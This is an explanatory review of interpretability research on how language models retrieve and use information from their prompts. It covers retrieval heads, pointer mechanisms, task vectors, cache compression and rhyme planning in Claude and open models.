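### Looking again at every step

*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the query-focused heads while models wrote. In one task, the prompt lists connections between points, and the model has to trace a route from one point to another. Only one connection leads out of each point on the route, so the model only needs to find the next connection in the list, several times in a row. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose the correct next connection almost every time in short lists, but only about 20% of the time at 32,000 tokens.

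At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5% in the list, but the total attention it received had fallen sharply. In a longer text, each head's attention is divided among more tokens.

DySCO is a method for strengthening that signal. Before the model writes each token, the method uses the query-focused heads to select the most relevant earlier tokens. It then adds $\log \beta$ to those tokens' attention scores in every head, where $\beta$ is a number greater than 1. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, this multiplies the selected tokens' weights by $\beta$ before the weights are scaled to add up to 1 again. If the selected tokens had a total weight of $s$, their new total is

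$$\frac{\beta s}{\beta s + (1 - s)}$$

With $\beta = 4$, for instance, a total of 0.2 becomes 0.5.

DySCO needs no training, and for long inputs it adds only a few per cent to the total computation. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points (a relative gain of 18%) on LongBench v2, a set of reasoning tasks over long texts, by 3.5 points (22%) on a test of finding one conversation among many similar ones, and by 3.5 points on checking claims against whole books. It helped little on the route task at 32,000 tokens, where the share of complete routes that Qwen3-8B got right rose only from 1% to 2%.

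Ye and colleagues also tried selecting the important tokens once, at the start, and boosting those same tokens throughout. In another version, they made a new selection at each step but used random heads.

| Qwen3-8B | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Tracing a route, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43.4 | 19 |
| Fixed selection from the start | 47.5 | 23 |
| New selection, random heads | 47.0 | 20 |
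| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 |

The fixed selection helped a little, but much less than selecting again at each step. If the model had identified at the start which parts of the text it would need, the two methods should have performed about equally, so on these tasks, what the model needs from the text changes as it writes.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, strengthened the retrieval heads through training instead. They had a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with these heads masked, and trained it to prefer the normal answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average score on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. The gains were largest where the model had to cite its sources (from 3.09 to 5.25) or rank passages (from 13.73 to 18.16). The training requests averaged only 64 tokens,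 so the model did not need to train on long documents to get better at searching them.

Some of this improvement did not depend on retrieval. When Ma and Okazaki masked an equal number of other heads to produce the worse answers, the score still rose by about a third of the full gain, to 47.19. Qwen3-8B improved by only 0.89 points at the same length, and masking random heads instead worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B's retrieval ability is spread over more heads, so masking the best ones harms its answers less and leaves a smaller difference between better and worse answers for the training to use. All the models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

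### How a model finds Carla's coffee

Retrieval heads carry an answer from the source to the output, but something has to direct them to the right place. Prakash and colleagues worked out how this happens when a model, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, reads very short stories. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains.

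By their account, the model gets to "coffee" in five steps:

1. As it reads the story, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. The researchers call these marks ordering IDs.
2. Attention copies the marks of each character and container to the drink that goes with them. The vector at "coffee" now contains an address ("second character, second container") as well as its own mark ("second drink").
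3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention copies their marks to the last token of the prompt, where they form a pointer.
4. Attention at the last token compares this pointer with the addresses at the two drinks. The one at "coffee" matches, and attention brings back the mark "second drink".
5. That mark becomes a new pointer. Attention follows it to "coffee" again and this time brings back the word itself.

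The model looks back at the same token twice, first to get a pointer and then to get the word itself. The evidence for the fifth step is a patch that changed the model's answer from coffee to beer when applied at layers where the last token held only a pointer, and from coffee to tea when applied at later layers.

To test the second step, the researchers wrote another version of the story with its two sentences reversed, so that Carla and her coffee came first. They replaced the vector at "beer" in the original story with the vector at "beer" from the reversed one, and did the same for "coffee". This swapped the two words' addresses without changing the words themselves. When asked about Carla's cup, the model now answered "beer", because the address at "beer" matched her pointer. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

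Another experiment tested whether the marks go to two places. The researchers swapped the marks at the characters and containers, using vectors from a story with the order reversed. This changed the answer only if they held the vectors at the drinks fixed. When those vectors could change, the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, so the model found the right drink. When they were held fixed, only the pointer changed, and it led to the wrong drink. A single stored link between Carla and coffee would not explain this difference.

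These two copies distinguish a lookback from an induction head. An induction head relies on a repeated word to find the right place in the text, but a lookback can connect the end of the question to "coffee" without any shared wording, because the model has stored matching copies at both places.

Prakash and colleagues found another lookback when the story added that Bob could see what Carla was doing, so he should know what is in the cup. Patching the sentence about what Bob could see changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In between, only patching both at once changed the answer, because the address was in one place and the pointer in the other, and changing just one broke the match. The researchers suspect that this lookback fetches Carla's mark, but they could not confirm it with only two characters.

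The stories follow fixed templates, and each experiment used 80 pairs that the model answered correctly. The researchers report the same mechanism in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and in Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so it isn't limited to small models.

### Where counting positions fails

A model can use "first" and "second" to tell two drinks apart, but in a list of twenty it would have to distinguish the eleventh from the twelfth. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested how well these position pointers work in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found two other kinds of pointer.

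Four pairs illustrate their method. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model looks up the answer. Each kind of pointer then leads to a different word.

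| Kind of pointer | What it encodes in the second prompt | Answer it gives in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The place where "pie" is | Pie |

With twenty groups, the positional pointer determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many others came from neighbouring groups, as if the pointer indicated a region rather than an exact place. The lexical and reflexive pointers were more precise and often determined which item the model chose.

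Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the output of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from these pointers. Predictions based on all three had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions based on an exact position alone had a similarity of 0.44, which is worse than treating every item as equally likely.

The reflexive pointer is close to being the answer, so the researchers checked that it wasn't the answer itself. They changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, then copied the vector from that prompt into the first. When they copied it just before the lookup, the model did not answer "cod", because the word the vector pointed to wasn't in the first prompt. When they copied it one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so the vector had changed from a pointer into the word within a single layer.

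Longer texts made the positional pointer less precise and the lexical pointer weaker. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Leaving an update until the question

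In all these cases, the text did not change the pairs after introducing them. If it does, the model could update its stored version immediately, or apply the change only when asked about the pairs. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models a prompt in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. Later in the prompt, they swapped the contents of R and S and asked what was in R.

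The model did most of the computation for its answer after the question. Using activation patching, Oh and Demberg found that information about the sock went directly from the word's original position to the end of the prompt. If the model had stored a new record of the boxes at the swap, this information should have passed through that record. Information about which boxes had changed places did pass through the swap sentence, so the model stored a compact representation of the change there. It applied that change when it needed the answer, then retrieved the information about the sock from the word's original position.

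In Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to do most of this. With only those heads active, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Guessing among the three objects would be right about a third of the time.

One group of heads selects where to look. The researchers took these heads' attention weights from a prompt where the answer was in the first box mentioned and copied them into the original prompt, where that box contained the rabbit. The model's score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79, enough to multiply its odds by nearly 900 against a word whose score stays the same. In a control where the two prompts differed only in their objects, copying the weights raised the score of the other prompt's answer by just 0.26. The heads passed on a location, and the content still came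 from the text there.

Oh and Demberg found this behaviour in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and it also held with more boxes and a second, irrelevant swap. Unlike finding Carla's coffee, this task requires the model to combine two facts, because no sentence in the prompt puts the sock in box R. The model mostly combines them only when the question requires it.

### Information that is present but not used

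Models do store some facts at tokens after the ones where the facts appeared. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read each character's main trait from later tokens. While the model read about one character, the probes could also recover the previous character's trait. The model kept the two traits separate by encoding them in different directions of the same vector.

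The model used these extra copies for some questions, such as who came after Alice in the list. But to answer whether anyone in the list was tall, or to give the tall person's name, it went back to the tall character's own tokens. The answer could also be decoded from the next character's tokens, but the model didn't use that copy.

This limitation affects models' comprehension. The sentence "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" relates two people to food in different ways. When a second sentence reversed the roles for drinks, most models, including GPT-4o and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, could not reliably identify what Bob prepared. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, and Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that newer frontier models may have developed better ways of linking facts. Results about pointers in smaller open models may therefore not fully describe the largest models.

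A model may look up the right fact and still not write it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 open models lists of eight nouns, each with an action word, followed by random text and a question about one of the nouns. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe at the last token could still identify the right action word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Some information about the right answer had therefore reached the last token, even though the model gave a different answer.

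To test whether this information could change the output, the researchers steered the models towards the answer the probe had read, without giving the probe the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, and random changes of the same size corrected fewer errors. The method also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, and in a separate test on four smaller models it corrected fewer than one in five errors. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the lookup failed.

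Nearly all these experiments ask for a word or phrase that is already in the prompt, so the model can leave the answer there and use a pointer to find it. But to check a claim against a book, the model has to compare several passages and reach a judgement that none of them states. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama models on this task, the 3-billion-parameter version found 94.6% of the relevant chapters and the 70-billion-parameter version found 98.2%. Using the chapters each model had selected, however, the smaller one scored 24.4% and the larger one 74.1%. Finding the right material was not enough for the smaller model, and it may not be enough when a model has to compose a summary or a rhyme.

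## Hiding the prompt after the model has read it

Researchers can test directly whether a model relies on looking back at its prompt by letting it read the prompt and then cutting off access partway through. The model should then fail if it needs to look back, and carry on if it has stored a full plan. Models can often carry on without examples that only showed them which task to perform, but they do much worse without the text they have to translate or answer questions about.

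### Masking the examples from a given layer upwards

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training, an ability called in-context learning. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) looked for the layer at which a model has recognised the task. Their prompts contained five English sentences with French translations, followed by a new English sentence. The only labels were "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to infer that it should translate from the examples or, in some versions, from an instruction.

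The researchers let the model read the examples normally in the lower layers and hid them from layer $\ell$ upwards. In those upper layers, they added a term to the score between query $i$ and key $j$:

$$q_i \cdot k_j + m_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to an example} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This hides the examples the same way the ordinary attention mask hides later tokens. The researchers repeated the test with the mask starting at each layer in turn and scored the translations with BLEU.

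When the mask started in the lowest layers, the models hardly translated. As the starting layer moved up, translation quality jumped within a few layers and then levelled off near the score without a mask. This happened at about layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B, layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B, and layers 13 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The number of examples had little effect on where it happened. StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, showed the same pattern on Python problems, levelling off at layer 19 in the 3B version and at layers 20 to 23 in the 7B version.

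Software could use this to skip work. If a model has $n$ layers and no longer needs its $k$ examples after layer $r$, Sia and colleagues estimate the saving as

$$\frac{n-r}{n} \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With 32 layers, five examples and a cut-off at layer 14, that is about 47% of the processing.

Hiding the English sentence made quality in the Llama 3.1 models begin to rise at a much later layer, and it often levelled off only a few layers before the top. An earlier version of the study, *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024), hid the whole input, including the sentence. GPT-Neo and an older 7-billion-parameter Llama then never matched their normal quality, whichever layer the mask began at. A model has absorbed the task by the middle layers, but for most of its layers it keeps reading the sentence it is translating.

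### Later layers are not later words

Even with the mask, a model can read its examples again for each word it writes. Suppose the mask begins at layer 16 and the model is about to write the tenth French word. The current position starts with a fresh vector, which can take in information from all five examples in layers 1 to 15. The same is true for every later word. The result therefore doesn't show that the model needs its examples only at the start of its output.

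The experiment therefore shows that the model can compute one token without access to the examples in its upper layers. It doesn't show that the model could lose the examples after the first word and still translate the rest. Testing that would require hiding the examples in every layer from a certain word onwards. The cached vectors of the English sentence would remain, and they may already contain information about the task from the examples. If the translation continued, the model must have stored the task outside the examples.

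Some experiments come close to this test by removing the examples altogether and leaving a single vector in their place.

### One vector in place of the examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer, which they call a task vector. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the vector at the arrow with the saved one. Because the saved vector came from a prompt ending in "Plum →", it could make the model name a colour but could not contain the answer for corn.

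The experiments covered 18 tasks in open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the task vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither the vector nor the examples, they reached only 10% to 20%.

The researchers also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt whose examples showed another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The model could still read the examples, but from that layer on it relied mainly on the vector, which agrees with the masking results.

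Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. They then restored one head at a time to its average output on proper prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The function vector $v_t$ for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs $\bar{a}_h^t$ of the most influential heads, $A$:

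$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^t$$

In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the researchers built the function vector from 100 of the 5,120 attention heads. Adding it to the last token of a prompt without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

A function vector holds much less than the output. The vector for antonyms is the same for every word, and the model's later layers have to find each word's antonym. Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference in a computer program, which identifies the procedure to run. Adding the vector in the last layers had little effect, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the task.

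Earlier in the prompt, information about the task is spread across the examples. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, replaced the vector at the last token of the examples in Llama 3.2 3B with one from a different task. The model never switched tasks, whichever of its 28 layers they changed, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from that token every time. When they replaced the vectors at all the example answers at once, in layer 8, the model switched in 94% of tests for one pair of tasks. The average over 56 pairs was 16.7%, and the pairs the method worked on had answers in similar formats. They did not replace the vector at the token just before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues had found their task vectors, so the two results are compatible.

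### What one vector does not carry

Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers. In later experiments, a single vector worked less well when the answer depended on the input in more complicated ways.

For example, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found that a task vector let a 7-billion-parameter Llama model turn lower case letters into upper case with 91% accuracy, and upper into lower with 99%. They then mixed the two tasks, as in "a → A, B → b", so the model had to switch each letter's case. The model was always right with examples in the prompt, but with the task vector its accuracy fell to 55%, because it usually chose the right letter but was close to guessing the case.

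Dong and colleagues suggest that a task vector works like a single example that blends all the original ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, one example with input $x_1$ and output $y_1$ gives the following prediction for a new input $x$:

$$Wx = y_1\,(x_1^{T} x), \qquad W = y_1 x_1^{T}$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of $y_1$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ requires both $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both vectors would then be multiples of $y_1$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. One example can therefore teach this simple model to copy a vector or reverse its sign, but not to swap two unrelated vectors.

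The proof covers only the simplified model, but the Llama model behaved much as the proof predicts. A task vector worked for copying letters (98%) and fairly well for antonyms, which are roughly opposite in sign (73%, compared with 83% with examples). It reached only 35% on a mixture of English-to-French and French-to-English translation, but that task is hard even with examples (54%).

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared a wider range of tasks. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, as percentages of correct answers:

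| Task | Eight examples | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing to upper case | 100 | 0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Translation | 68.8 | 0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 |
| Removing duplicates from a list | 76.6 | 0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Reversing a list | 67.2 | 0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.8 | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 |

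Both kinds of vector did well on converting to upper case and poorly on reversing a list. Function vectors restored much of Qwen3-8B's ability to remove duplicates, but reached only 2.3% on that task in two Llama models.

The task operator in the last column is the researchers' own method. It starts from an exact identity. An attention head's output is a weighted average of values, so it can be split into a part from the examples and a part from everything else:

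$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u$ is the head's output with the examples, $u'$ is its output with the examples hidden, $w$ is the share of its attention that goes to tokens outside the examples, and $b$ is what the examples contribute. If 30% of a head's attention goes to the examples, $w$ is 0.7. Xiong and colleagues measured $w$ and $b$ on a set of prompts with examples and averaged them. They then removed the examples and applied these averages in every layer and at every token, including each token the model wrote.

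To test where the examples matter, the researchers stopped applying the averages at the tokens the model was writing. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 39.1% to 18.0% on reversing lists, from 17.2% to 2.3% on removing duplicates, and from 86.2% to 77.3% on school mathematics. It stayed at 100% on changing words to upper case. In the harder tasks, the model still uses the examples while it writes its answer. The information it uses at that stage is partly general, since averages from other questions restored much of its accuracy.

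### Tasks that form just in time

If a prompt calls for several tasks in a row, a model could set them all up before it starts writing, or set up each one when it is due. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these happens in Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion.

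The researchers first looked for the tokens where usable task vectors form. Each example had a question after "Q:" and an answer after "A:". They took vectors from the letters, colons and line breaks, and patched each into the same place in a prompt without examples. In most tasks, only the vector from the last colon, where the model has to start its answer, restored the model's performance. Vectors from the other tokens restored almost none of it, although a simple decoder could identify the task nearly perfectly from all of them.

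In the Gemma models, the vector at that colon worked for 12 of 14 simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, translation and picking a word from a list. It failed on the two tasks that involve counting how many of three words are colours or fruit. Even after 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models had with the examples in view. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector does not provide. The Qwen3 models also had trouble with other tasks, including translation into French, so which tasks fail depends on the model.

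The researchers then combined tasks. One combination required an antonym, a capital city and a French translation, so the answer to "upper, Greece, artists" was "lower, Athens, artistes". Given the vector from the colon, the models could write the first word but not the others. They could still attend to the colon when writing later tokens, so they could have used a plan for all three tasks if the vector had contained one.

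The later tasks formed at the commas. Li and colleagues took the vector at a comma from a prompt with examples and inserted it at the matching comma in a prompt without them. Across six models, the next answer was right 20% to 46% of the time, compared with less than 1% when they inserted the colon's vector there. The comma's vector did not help with later answers, which were right at most 1.6% of the time.

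This is good evidence that models defer parts of the task, not just the wording of the answer. But when the answer repeated one task or rearranged a list, the colon's vector was sometimes enough for the model to write several words. The comma vectors worked less well than vectors for single tasks, and the researchers think that the colon and comma each hold part of what the model needs. A failed transplant is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a transplant would miss a plan spread over several layers or tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues faced the same limit when they moved the vector at a line break into an empty context to test what information it held about the next paragraph.

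### Taking away the document

A vector that encodes the instruction "translate into French" can replace five examples because each example demonstrates the same task. The facts in a document are harder to replace. RecurrentGemma lost almost all its accuracy when Michalak and Abreu hid the relevant sentence only while the model wrote its answer. Models with masked retrieval heads made up answers.

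A model summarising an article may need the source for some words but not others. After "the prime", it can guess "minister" without reading the article, but it may need the article to write the minister's name. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, sorted the words that summarisation models wrote by how much each depended on the source. Some relied heavily on the source, some came from general knowledge of language, and others fell in between.

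If a model still produces a word when the source is removed, it may have stored the word as part of a plan, or it may have memorised the phrase in training. Xu and Durrett used their method to find such memorised phrases. To detect a plan, researchers need to test words the model could not have guessed and remove the source only after the model has read it.

Work on saving memory provides larger but less clean tests of this kind. The key-value cache takes up a lot of memory in long texts, so developers try to delete or compress parts of it. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) distinguishes compressing the prompt's entries from compressing only the entries of tokens that the model has written. Only compressing the prompt's entries tests whether the model still needs the prompt.

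*Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) reports accuracy on five sets of questions when a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model kept only a fraction of its cache. The table shows the methods with the lowest and highest average scores at 1/8 of the original cache size, and the method with the highest average at 1/32.

| Type of question | Full cache | 1/8, lowest | 1/8, highest | 1/32, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
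| Single facts (NQ) | 68% | 0% | 52% | 68% |
| Combining two facts (HotpotQA) | 60% | 8% | 64% | 68% |
| Several linked steps (MuSiQue) | 36% | 0% | 44% | 40% |
| Many correct answers (QAMPARI) | 64% | 0% | 60% | 68% |
| Several conditions at once (QUEST) | 44% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

All the scores are multiples of 4%, which fits 25 questions in each set, so differences of one or two questions mean little, but the gap between methods is far larger. When the choice of what to keep was poor, the model could answer almost nothing, so it had no other usable copy of the answers. But the scores near zero may be partly due to a damaged cache that disrupted the model's writing in general.

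A cache that keeps 1/32 of a 32,000-token text still holds 1,000 tokens, which is enough room for the few passages that matter to a question. If a method keeps those passages, the model can still look back at them, so the high scores do not show that the model had stored its answers before the cache shrank.

Models also seem to need the source's content more than the exact numbers in the cache. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that shrinking the stored vectors to a sixteenth of their size changed scores by less than one point. H2O and TOVA, which delete whole tokens, performed poorly in the same tests. We would expect this under deferral, because a model that fetches content late needs every relevant token to remain available but may work with a less precise copy of each.

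*Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) tested how compressing the cache affects accuracy in question answering, summarisation and learning from examples, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The effect depended strongly on the task, and the full cache was not always the most accurate. KIVI, which stores each number less precisely, gave stable results on all three tasks.

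*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that deleting more tokens from the cache also made models stop following instructions, some sooner than others. The pattern depended on both the model and the deletion method. If the models had stored what they needed from every instruction before they began to write, deleting the original tokens should have made little difference to how well they followed any instruction.

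## A rhyme chosen before the line is written

Rhyming couplets are a good place to look for a stored plan because the model can't copy the rhyming word from earlier text, the way it can usually copy the answer to a question about a document. The first line sets the sound that the second line should end on, but the model has to find a word with that sound and lead up to it naturally. If the model chooses that word before it starts the second line, it has to store the choice somewhere.

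The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

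The model could have improvised this line, writing something sensible about hunger and picking a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it. The researchers expected improvisation.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

The neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks are hard to interpret because each usually responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what Haiku's feed-forward blocks compute. The transcoder has 30 million features, but only a small share are active at any token. People can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. For example, one feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled.

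The researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, kept the attention weights that Haiku had computed for the prompt, and added a correction for what the features failed to reproduce. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones and trace a word in the output back to the features that caused it. This gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method takes the attention weights as given, it also can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another.

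The trace for "rabbit" led back to the line break. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for words with a similar ending. Those features then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These supported other features that make the model write "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Features for both words were therefore active before the model had written any of the second line.

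### Changing the word before the line begins

A trace through the transcoder is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added the "green" feature, which they had found in a different poem. They did this at one token at a time. The last word of the couplet changed only when they intervened at the line break, even though later tokens could also attend to the first line.

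The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When Lindsey and colleagues traced what led the model to write "like", they found the same "rabbit" features at the line break, supporting features that are active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way to get from hunger to an animal. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines without the comparison, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

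The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After the opening line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it described the path of "a lone white rabbit". In another sample, which the researchers count as a success, the "rabbit" line ended in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

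Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light". If the model had chosen its last word by looking back at the first line when that word was due, it should have written a word that rhymed. In most of these poems it wrote the injected word instead, even though it could still attend to the first line. However, Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for the strength of their injections, and a strong injection might override a lookup that would normally have more influence.

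They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder has no features for some words, or the model does not always plan.

### The same couplet in a later Claude model

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to this couplet with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained two copies of the model together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn that description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The description of the activation at the line break after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

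The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. One line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the method worked only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

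When the researchers replaced the whole vector at the line break with the one for the edited description, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. The same replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently produced "mouse". The researchers suggest that Opus 4.6 may use its plan at a different layer or spread it over several tokens, or that their reconstruction was not accurate enough. Anthropic had published the couplet in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. In that case, "rabbit" at the line break could be partly a memory of this line.

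### Steering 23 open models at a single token

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, and training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore used a simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide planning into forward planning, in which the model forms an early representation of a later word, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

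They used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. From 85 of these lines per family, they built steering vectors in the usual way, from the difference between two averages:

$$s_{1 \to 2} = m\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1), \qquad m = 1.5$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average activations, at a chosen layer and token, for first lines in the original and target rhyme families. Suppose the average is $(2, 1)$ for lines that rhyme with "sick" and $(4, 0)$ for lines that rhyme with "pain". The difference is $(2, -1)$, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives the steering vector $(3, -1.5)$. The researchers found that a multiplier slightly above 1 gave more consistent results, perhaps because it makes up for errors in the averages.

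They added this vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line without further changes. They sampled 50 second lines for each of the 20 remaining first lines. In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in the target rhyme about as often as normal lines rhymed correctly. The exceptions were two models that rhymed poorly anyway, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

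Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly at the line break. Researchers disagree about what steering at the last word shows, because it may only change the sound that the model looks back at when it writes later tokens. The results from the two Gemma models are therefore the best evidence in this study for a separate planning site like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

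### Whether the words lead up to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by checking whether a model would complete a second line with the same rhyme when it couldn't see the first line. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the rest. If it had chosen the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, it should produce a word that rhymes with "trick" more often than chance. They estimated chance from how often the other nine rhyme families appeared.

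All 23 models scored above chance. Lines the models wrote under steering also led to the target rhyme about as reliably as normal lines led to their own rhymes, so steering had changed more than the last word. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on.

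This test shows that the rhyme influenced the earlier words, but not where the model kept the rhyme. A model that looked back at "brick" before each word and favoured words that could lead to a rhyme would also pass.

The open models also seem to plan a sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the two larger Gemma models at the line break towards either "light" or "night", which belong to the same rhyme family. This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between rhyme families had. They suggest that planning for a specific word may need a larger model. If so, the smaller models store the rhyme sound at the line break and choose the word later.

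In Gemma 2 9B, the line break carries more than the sound of the word before it. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's vectors into features much as a transcoder does. One feature was active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not on the line break after the second line, even though that line also ended in a rhyming word. If the line break carried only the previous word's sound, the feature should have been active in both places. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature was active on the rhyming words but not on either line break, which fits the weak effect of steering at the line break in that model.

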